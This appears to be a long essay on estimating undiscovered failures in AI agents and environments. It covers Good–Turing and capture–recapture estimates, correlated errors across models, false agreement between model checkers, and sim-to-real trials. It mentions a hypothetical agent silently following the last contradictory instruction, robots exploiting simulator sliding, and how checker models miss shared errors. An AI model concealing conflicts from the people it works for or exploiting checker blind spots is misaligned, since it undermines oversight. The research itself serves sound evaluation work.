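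The method assumes that each species keeps roughly the same probability throughout. AFL breaks this assumption because it reuses inputs that found new paths, although the effect fades as discoveries slow down. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme forecast that AFL would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it covered 83.3%. POET, PAIRED and GPT-Red also change what they generate as they learn, so they would have the same problem.

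In a second paper, *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) adds that the guarantee covers only failures that the checking software can detect. If an input gave an attacker administrator rights without crashing anything, the fuzzer would record the run as normal.

The estimate is also unreliable in small samples. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses it to decide when to stop a clustering algorithm, warns that a rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early. Suppose an agent has one type of failure, which occurs in 3% of runs. In 25 runs, there is a 47% chance that it never occurs, in which case both $f_1$ and the estimate are zero. A team that recalculates after every run and stops at the first low value is especially likely to stop on one that is low by chance.

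### Letting users do the sampling

A fuzzer's estimates apply to its own random inputs, which may have little to do with how people use the software. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to bug reports from people who test a product before release. Each report is one observation, and each distinct bug is a type. The share of reports whose bug was reported only once estimates the chance that a user will encounter a bug that testing missed.

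The formula's derivation assumes that every bug reported only once comes from an unlimited supply of bugs so rare that no two users ever encounter the same one. But some of those bugs are ordinary ones that happened to be reported once. Counting them as part of the unlimited supply makes the estimate too high on average, so the paper calls it an upper bound.

In any one sample, however, the estimate can easily be too low. They tested it on an invented product with 20 equally common bugs:

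| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples where the estimate was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the supposed upper bound holds little more than half the time. It holds in 89% of samples in the last row, but mainly because testers had already found all 20 bugs in about that many, which left nothing to underestimate. In the other 11%, at least one bug was missing, so the true value was at least 5%. The estimate could reach that only if five or more bugs had each come up exactly once, which is very unlikely after 100 reports. The estimate was therefore almost always too low when bugs remained to be found. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a margin for sampling error, which a team needs if it wants a real upper bound.

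The method also needs data that count each encounter with a bug, such as automatic crash reports. In many public bug archives, most bugs have a single entry however many people encountered them. If every bug has one entry, every bug is a singleton and the estimate is 100%. So far, the method's inventors have tested it only on made-up populations.

Fixing bugs makes an earlier estimate of undiscovered failures obsolete. If a crash at sign-in stops 30% of testers, fixing it lets them reach screens they had never seen, where they may find new bugs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore limit each estimate to the current version of the software. Retraining an agent on the failures found so far also changes the system, so the developer needs to start counting again.

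### Comparing two teams' findings

Another method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Researchers catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked. To apply this to failures, two teams test the same system separately and compare the failures they found.

Suppose the first team finds 40 failures and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 failures are half of the total, which must be 60. In general,

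$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that the teams found and $m$ is the number they share. The teams have found 50 different failures between them, so about 10 remain. The margin is wide even if all the assumptions hold. A version of the formula with a small correction, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) sets out along with its variance, gives a 95% range of roughly 50 to 70.

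The calculation assumes that a failure the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. This is often false, because some failures are easy for everyone. Suppose there are really 100 failures, half of them easy and half hard. The first team finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the second finds 55% and 5%. The teams never communicate. On average, the results are:

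| | Total | First team | Second team | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 35 | 27.5 | 19.25 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 | 19.5 |

These are almost the same counts as before, and the estimate is about 62, although the true number is 100. If $a$ and $b$ are the two teams' chances of finding a particular failure, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$N \times \frac{\text{average of } a \times \text{average of } b}{\text{average of } ab}.$$

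When the same failures are easy for both teams to find, their findings overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so using two of them as the teams would probably make the underestimate worse.

This kind of error can be large. In 1998, Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines, and noted that their estimate was a lower limit because the engines tended to find the same pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that a later analysis, which allowed for some pages being easier to find, produced an estimate about 2.5 times higher.

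Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, ran a more controlled test, using capture–recapture to count actions missing from an AI agent's logs. With only the two logs that lost records in the same outages, the method's 95% range contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, out of 316 to 353. When the final state of the agent's environment was added as another record, the range contained the true number in 269 runs. In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The range then contained the true number less than a fifth of the time but was barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have detected the problem from the output.

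### When are two failures the same?

All these methods count types, so someone has to decide what a type is. Suppose the office agent once sent an invoice to the wrong customer and once sent a payslip to the wrong employee. If these are separate types, each occurred once. If both are "sent a document to the wrong person", that type occurred twice. The team then has 10 types that occurred once, and the estimate drops from 1.2% to 1.0%. If the team treats each of the 120 failures as unique, the estimate is 12%. If it groups them all into one type, "did the task wrong", the estimate is zero.

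Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the same effect with real data in *Blind-Spot Mass*, which estimates how much of a system's real use falls in states with too little training data. They first sorted 1,533 short recordings from body-worn sensors into 14 states by activity. Adding the sensor's tilt made 44 states, and adding movement intensity made 78. Each refinement raised the estimated share of poorly covered use, although the recordings were the same. The estimates use raw frequencies, which give a state that never occurred a probability of zero, so they measure thin coverage rather than missing states. The method also assumes that the recordings are a random sample of real use.

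For ordinary software, *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reasonably counts two bug reports as the same if fixing the underlying cause of one would also resolve the other. An engineer can find that cause in specific lines of code, but an AI model's weights have no such lines. The nearest equivalent would be to train the model on one failure and see whether the other goes away. This is expensive, and the answer might depend on how long the training lasts.

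Errors in deciding which failures are the same can make the estimates too high or too low. Suppose the two teams share 20 failures, but whoever compares the lists misses 5 of them because the teams described them differently. The shared count falls to 15 and the estimate rises from 60 to 80. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading an animal's DNA create "ghost" individuals that researchers never catch again.

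Language models increasingly sort failures into categories, and their tendencies affect the result. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), an automated classifier sorted the reasoning failures of 12 models. The most common category was the same for all 12, but the paper concludes that this was mostly due to the classifier.

### Estimates for language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models, though often for purposes other than counting failures. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a method related to the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much a model knows but has not yet expressed. Theodoro cites one study that used capture–recapture to judge how complete a language model's security audit was, and another that used it to count labelling errors. In the second study, the ranges were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

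Published lists of language-model errors rarely contain enough information to estimate undiscovered failures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that they give the final number of categories, such as 17 for more than 10,000 failures, without showing how that number grew as more failures were examined. It proposes drawing samples of different sizes from one deployment's failures and plotting the number of categories in each.

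*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) plots the share of known failure categories found as more runs are sampled, using 3,211 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. Samples of 50 runs contained all 17 broad categories but only 81% of the 26 detailed ones. That share rose to 95% with 500 runs and 99% with 2,000. A team using the broad categories could therefore have stopped after 50 runs, but one using the detailed categories would still have been finding new types after 2,000. The curve has to reach 100% at 3,211 runs because the list contains only categories that occur in those runs.

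The best evidence on how these estimates behave comes from language models that search for bugs in software. Paina and colleagues had models examine 20 software projects and compared their reports with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. A statistical model that assumed a fixed number of discoverable bugs, fitted to repeated runs, estimated a total of 7,577. The runs had already reported 7,472, which would mean the search was 99% complete. But new runs kept reporting new bugs, and a statistical model with a core of frequently reported bugs and an unlimited number of rare ones fitted the results better.

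Their figures also allow capture–recapture estimates with different pairs of teams. An average run of GPT-5.6 Luna reported 2,774 bugs, and a second run repeated about 57% of them. Treating the two runs as the two teams gives a total of about 4,900, which is fewer than repeated runs had already reported. The same run found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, so using the maintainers as the second team raises the estimate about sevenfold, to about 36,000. Neither figure is reliable. The first is too low because two runs of one model tend to find the same bugs, and the second is probably too high because models and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bug. Some of the model's reports were also wrong.

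### Why no estimate can reach outside the support

These methods describe only what the generator can produce, even with perfect sorting, independent teams and millions of runs. This can be proved in a few lines.

Let $S$ be the generator's support, and consider two worlds, A and B, in which the policy takes the same actions in every situation in $S$, with the same results and scores. The worlds differ only outside $S$, in situations that make up a share $q$ of real use. The policy handles all of those situations acceptably in world A and fails in all of them in world B.

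1. Every test run takes place inside $S$, so any given record of $n$ runs is equally likely in both worlds.
2. An estimate is a calculation from that record, so it has the same chance of taking any given value in both worlds.
3. For any given record, the chance that the next real task leads to a failure of an unlisted type is higher in world B by $q$.

If $T$ is the estimate, and $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the true chances in the two worlds, then

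$$|T-U_A| + |T-U_B| \ge U_B - U_A = q.$$

So the average error must be at least $q/2$ in one of the two worlds, regardless of the number of runs or the method of calculation.

Suppose that in 5% of the office agent's real tasks, two managers have given contradictory instructions, and the generator never writes such a task. In the other 95%, real tasks have the same mix as the generated ones. In world A, the agent notices the contradiction and asks what to do. In world B, it follows whichever instruction came last and tells nobody. If the 1.2% estimate happens to be exactly right for generated tasks, the figures are:

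| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure types seen once in 1,000 runs | 12 | 12 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| True chance of an unlisted failure in real use | 1.1% | 6.1% |

The true figure for world A is 95% of 1.2%, and world B adds the missing 5%. With enough further runs, the estimate would approach zero in both worlds, but the true figure in world B would never fall below 5%.

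Capture–recapture has the same limit. Two teams could test the agent with this generator in complete isolation, and neither would ever see a task with contradictory instructions.

Böhme acknowledges this limit, using the example of a flaw in an Android app that appears only when the phone's battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the estimate covers only what that fuzzer, or an attacker with a similar one, might find. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that generate ideas, check them and train on the successes. The Good–Turing estimate shows how repetitive the current batch is, but it doesn't measure how much remains undiscovered overall. Extending what the generator can produce requires other means, such as broader exploration or human guidance.

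The proof applies only to the data. An engineer who reads the generator's code might notice immediately that no task has two managers, but only because they know something about offices.

### Another sampler, or an assumption

Sampling tasks from a different source can reveal failures that the original generator would miss. If 5% of real tasks contain contradictory instructions, a random sample of 60 real tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one such task. That sample could reveal a failure that a million tasks from a generator that never writes contradictory instructions would not, provided that somebody recognises it. A second generator with the same gap would not help. In 2018, Böhme listed combining estimates from fuzzers that cover different inputs as a problem for future research.

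The alternative is to assume something that connects what the team can't see to what it can. The simplest such assumption is a limit on the share of real tasks that fall outside the support. If the team has good reason to set that limit at 5%, the 1.2% becomes a worst case of about 6%. However, the limit has to come from knowledge of real offices.

With two teams, the assumption can be about how closely their findings are related. Theodoro tried a version in which the analyst states a number $\Gamma$, the factor by which the odds of the second team finding a failure are higher if the first team found it. In the example with 40, 30 and 20 failures, the estimated total becomes $50 + 10\Gamma$. If the teams' findings are independent, $\Gamma = 1$ and the total is 60, while $\Gamma = 5$ gives 100. The analyst can't tell from the two lists which value is right, but this method does make the assumption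 explicit.

Developers could also estimate how a system will handle features they missed by testing it on known features left out of training. Suppose a driving simulator contains 40 kinds of road user. The developers remove each kind in turn, retrain the car without it, and test the car on the kind they removed. If the car handles the removed kind in 36 of the 40 tests, they might guess that it would handle about 90% of the kinds they never listed. This assumes that unlisted road users are like listed ones, but the developers listed the kinds that came to mind, and the others may well be stranger and harder to handle.

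## Do independent designers and models miss different things?

A developer could have several people or companies build environments separately, then pool them. If one designer forgets ambulances and another remembers them, the pooled set still includes ambulances. How much pooling helps depends on whether the designers forget different things.

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer is used. The method's advocates assumed that the programs would fail independently. If so, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one input in a million.

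In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

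The students' programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the 27 fail on the same case is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j),$$

where the product is the chance that none fails and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. For these programs, that gives about 126 cases in a million, a tenth of the actual number. One program from California failed 97 times, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same cases. By chance, they would have shared about 0.2 failures.

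Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' mathematics, not the specification. Their experiment used a single small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

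### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen without any contact between the programmers. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

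$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Capture–recapture tends to underestimate undiscovered failures for the same reason.

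The second term can easily be larger than the first. Suppose ordinary inputs make up 95% of the total, and 1% of programmers fail on each of them, while 80% fail on each of the rest. An average program then fails on about 5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.25% of inputs, but in this example they both fail on 3.2%, or 13 times as many.

Redundancy can still help when failures aren't independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that when Knight and Leveson's programs voted in groups of three, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

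We can apply Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to what designers leave out, by letting $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of designers who would omit situation $x$. A pooled collection lacks $x$ only if every designer omits it, which for $n$ designers chosen at random has probability $\theta(x)^n$:

| Proportion who would omit it | Missing with 1 designer | With 3 designers | With 10 designers |
|---|---|---|---|
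| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If 30% of designers forget a situation, at least one of ten independent designers will almost certainly include it. All ten will probably miss a situation that 99% forget, and hiring ten more would only reduce the chance that everyone misses it to 82%.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programmers who use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. If methods A and B have difficulty functions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the chance that a program from each will fail on the same random input is

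$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose a program written with method A fails 40% of the time on half the inputs and never on the other half, while one written with method B does the reverse. Each fails 20% of the time overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 4% of inputs, but they never fail on the same input.

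Littlewood and colleagues say that better-than-independent behaviour may turn out to be a mathematical curiosity, since nobody could justify assuming it in a real project. A weaker result is more useful. Because $(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2$ can't be negative,

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2]+E[\theta_B^2]\right).$$

A mixed pair, with one program made using method A and one using method B, therefore fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If the two methods are about equally good, mixing them is a safe choice. If B is much worse than A, though, two programs made with A may be better than one of each. Littlewood and colleagues add that developers seldom know the strengths of their methods well enough to work out which pair is better.

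For environment designers, this suggests varying how they decide what to include, as well as who decides. Ten engineers who each list road users from memory will tend to remember the same ones. If one of them works through the official categories of registered vehicles instead, that list will include ambulances even if the engineer wouldn't have thought of them. It won't include deer, but another engineer could find those in insurance claims.

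### Holding out one author's work

A developer with environments from several designers can test how much the designers' assumptions differ. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran this kind of test on three language datasets that recorded who wrote each example. One was OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions by 84 people. For each of five groups of five writers, the researchers trained a model on everyone else's questions and tested it on the group's own. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for every group than with a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half the groups, by up to 10 points on one and 5 on the other.

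A model may do worse on some writers' examples because those examples are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a writer's examples into the training data and tested the model on the rest. If difficulty were the only cause, this should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and another question set, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive writers, so the model had mainly been unfamiliar with how they wrote. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that those writers' examples were harder.

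The same test would work on a collection of training environments. Suppose a lab has customer-service tasks from five contractors. It trains a model on four contractors' tasks, tests it on the fifth's, and repeats this for each contractor. It then runs each test again with a few of the held-out contractor's tasks added to the training set. The success rates might look like this:

| Held-out contractor | Random split of the same size | Contractor's tasks | After training on a few of them |
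|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 62% | 64% |
| E | 80% | 61% | 78% |

D's tasks are probably just harder. E's seem to involve something that the other contractors' tasks lack and that the model can learn quickly. When the lab's staff read the failed attempts, they find that the customers in E's tasks sometimes change their minds halfway through a conversation, which never happens in the other contractors' tasks. The lab could find this difference without suspecting it in advance, because it only needed to know who had built each task. A removal test or a designed experiment requires someone to name a factor first.

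The result doesn't show whether E is right. Perhaps real customers change their minds and the other four contractors forgot that, or perhaps E's grader enforces an odd refund rule that no real shop uses. In either case, the model would do badly at first and improve after a few examples. Someone who knows about real customers has to judge which it is.

The lab also has to choose what to split by. If A and E both used the same language model to write their tasks, holding out only E leaves that model's assumptions in the training set through A's tasks. The lab should hold out both, and could run further tests by template or by the country where the contractors work. Even holding out every task a model wrote may not be enough, because in the sentence-pair experiments described earlier, clues that a classifier learned from one model's writing also worked well on other models' writing.

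The test can't detect an assumption that all five contractors share. If none of them wrote a task in which a customer calls on behalf of an elderly parent, that omission won't lower the score of a model trained on four contractors' tasks and tested on the fifth's, so every row of the table will look normal. In the earlier equation for rewards across many environments, holding out a contractor can reveal an environment's own error, $u_i$, but not the shared error, $b$, which averaging can't remove either.

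### Models as designers

Because language models now write many environments, it matters whether different models make different mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected by chance.

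Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, the same one Knight and Leveson had thought free of such faults. Similarly, if a lab sends one brief to five contractors, anything the brief leaves out may be missing from all five environments.

Voting still helped, as it had with the students' programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million cases, and a group of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

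*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. Having five programs vote raised the chance of passing every test for a problem from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. That share fell below 30% when all the voting programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. So asking one model to play five different designers probably adds less variety than using five models.

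Even different models often make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
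|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate. On Helm, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 5 points higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy. On HuggingFace, the differences were about 7 points for a shared company and about 1 point for accuracy. The questions may partly explain the link with accuracy, since those that strong models get wrong are more likely to have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Still, replacing two weak models with two strong ones may make the remaining errors more alike.

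Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, and the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. If the judge and the other model both gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. The judges underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

Models could share people's blind spots as well, since they learn from what people write. The direct evidence is thin. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation arises because Spiro measured error by subtracting the same real outcome from each forecast, so even two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. The models' forecasts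 tended to be most biased on the same topics as human forecasts made before ChatGPT, but the comparison covered only five topics and wasn't quite statistically significant.

### When two checkers accept the same false claim

Developers often have one model check another's work, for example to confirm that a task is solvable or that a grader is fair. If the checker disagrees, someone can investigate. If both models accept a false claim, nobody gets a warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Suppose the two checkers accept a proportion $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. The proportion of false claims that both accept is

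$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, independence predicts that both will accept $0.10 \times 0.05$, or 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is

$$0.005 + 0.3 \times 0.300 \times 0.218 \approx 0.025,$$

or about 2.5%, five times as much. If their errors were independent, the first checker would catch 90% of the second one's mistakes. With this correlation, it catches only about half. When the first checker makes every mistake that the second one makes, false agreement reaches its maximum of 5%, and the first catches none of them.

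Calculating false agreement this way requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without that knowledge. They give each checker two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The proportion of claim pairs where this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

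Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip and prove that no method can guarantee a higher floor from the answers alone. A shared flip looks the same as correct agreement, because swapping which claim in the pair was true would turn one into the other without changing the checkers' answers.

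They tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on several datasets. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. The floor works best on checkers that contradict themselves. A checker trained to be consistent seldom accepts both claims, so its floor can be close to zero even if it makes many mistakes.

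A designer's blind spot is likely to be a consistent mistake. We could ask two models whether a driving simulator includes every type of vehicle that a car must give way to, and then whether any are missing. If the simulator lacks ambulances and both models overlook them, each will answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Those answers are consistent, so the floor doesn't reveal the mistake.

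### Choosing models that fail differently

A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different model family, such as Llama to check Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues found that this reduces correlation more reliably than it reduces false agreement. They judged claims using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. They tried two kinds:

| | Error correlation, same family | Different families | False agreement, same family | Different families |
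|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The formula shows why a lower correlation can achieve so little. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%. But if the new checker is slightly worse and accepts 23% of false claims, false agreement is 9.0%, which is only half the improvement. In the experiment, two of the five families had only one model each, and these were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement under logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

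False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, so Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring a pair's accuracy and shared errors instead of relying on which families the models belong to. They turned off extended reasoning in the six models that had it, so their measurements may not apply to checkers that reason before answering.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide than the family name. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests, drawn from the same collection as the Artificial Hivemind study, and used file compression to measure how differently the models write. A compression program shortens text by finding patterns in it, so two answers with similar patterns take up less space when the program compresses them together.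 If the shorter of two compressed answers takes up $a$ bytes, the longer takes up $b$, and the two compressed together take up $c$, their distance is

$$\frac{c-a}{b}.$$

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 620 bytes together, their distance is $(620-400)/500$, or 0.44. If they have no patterns in common, they compress to 900 bytes together and their distance is 1.

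This distance also depends on how long the answers are and which characters they use. To remove that influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances didn't predict. They call the result inferred generative-process diversity because they take it as a sign of how differently two models produce their answers.

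They then tested whether pairs of models that write differently also make different mistakes on ten benchmarks unrelated to the requests. After they allowed for accuracy and differences in meaning, more diverse pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten. The average correlation was −0.216, so the measure explains only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. When they used better models to measure meaning, the correlation weakened to −0.128 or −0.106. Other versions of their measure gave somewhat stronger results.

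A weak relationship between pairs can still be useful for choosing a group. Tieman and Markou formed groups of five models that answered by majority vote. The most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally accurate groups. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. This is a useful improvement from a measure that needs only ordinary chat answers and no answer key, and a lab could use it to choose which models write or check its environments. However, Tieman and Markou tested it only on questions with fixed answers, so their results don't cover cases where a model leaves out something nobody asked about.

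Most of the gain came from questions that at least one model in the group got right. A question that all five models get wrong is more like a blind spot, because voting can't correct it. Choosing diverse groups reduced the number of those questions by only 0.39 per 100.

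## What can trials outside the designers' environment reveal?

Running the system somewhere that none of the designers or models built might expose a blind spot they all share, which comparing them with one another won't do. The most direct method is a paired trial, in which the same system attempts the same task in the simulator and in reality. A consistent difference between the results means that the simulator is wrong about something.

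In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested nine navigation models that had learned in a simulator called Habitat to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. The researchers set up cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three different arrangements, scanned each one with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each model then drove five routes three times in each arrangement, both in the real room and in its replica. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

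The researchers calculated the correlation between the models' simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and a correlation near 0 means that a model's simulated score barely helps predict its real one. The correlation for success rates was 0.18 with the settings from a public competition held in 2019. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

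One cause was that Habitat let the simulated robot slide along a wall it hit at an angle, whereas the real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Many simulators and game engines allow sliding because it feels smooth when a person is at the controls. The models had learned to steer into obstacles and slide around them, and some of their shortcuts effectively passed through walls.

The poor match prompted the team to look for a cause, so nobody had to suspect sliding in advance. Testing the models in more simulated buildings would not have prompted that search, since sliding worked there too.

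### How far does one room generalise?

Kadian and colleagues then tried to make the simulator a better predictor. They tested 22 settings, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no random error. The competition settings already had no random error, so turning off sliding alone raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844.

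However, the researchers chose this setting using the same nine models and the same room behind the reported result. Nine models is also a very small sample, so a standard calculation gives a wide 95% range for the true correlation, about 0.41 to 0.97, even before allowing for the choice among 22 settings.

Turning off sliding corrects a known physical error, so it should help in any building. When the team turned it off in scans of other buildings, one model's score for reaching its goal efficiently fell from 0.66 to 0.35, so that model relied on sliding outside the test room too. The simulator also predicted best without any random error, which is more surprising because no real robot moves exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may have been unrealistic. They did not test a second real room, so the figure of 0.844 may not hold elsewhere.

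The real room was also a designed environment. The team used boxes as obstacles because the robot's camera and laser scanner could both detect them easily, whereas a table or chair has only narrow legs at the scanner's height. A robot that regularly drove into chair legs could therefore have passed every trial.

### Agreement in newer simulators

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a much more detailed simulator for robot arms. The company trained a policy only on real demonstrations and tested it on eight tasks, both in reality and in simulated copies. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.96 on five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, but fell to 0.74 with the addition of three tasks that required precision. These correlations compare one policy's results across tasks, while the 0.844 compared different policies. They measure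 how well simulated results predict which tasks are hard, and don't show whether those results predict which of two policies is better.

In one of the precision tasks, the robot placed a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. In simulation it often missed on the first try, which could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy couldn't recover from that. Similar success rates could also hide differences in behaviour. The robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but in simulation it typically needed many tries to pick the spoon up.

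Policies can rank quite differently in simulation and on real robots. In *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) introduce PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, which uses a model to estimate from video how far a robot has got with its task. They compared nine policies that appeared on both the simulated and real leaderboards of the RoboDojo benchmark. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure. On the six tasks that the leaderboards shared, performance dropped most from simulation to reality when the task needed precise alignment or involved complicated contact, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes.

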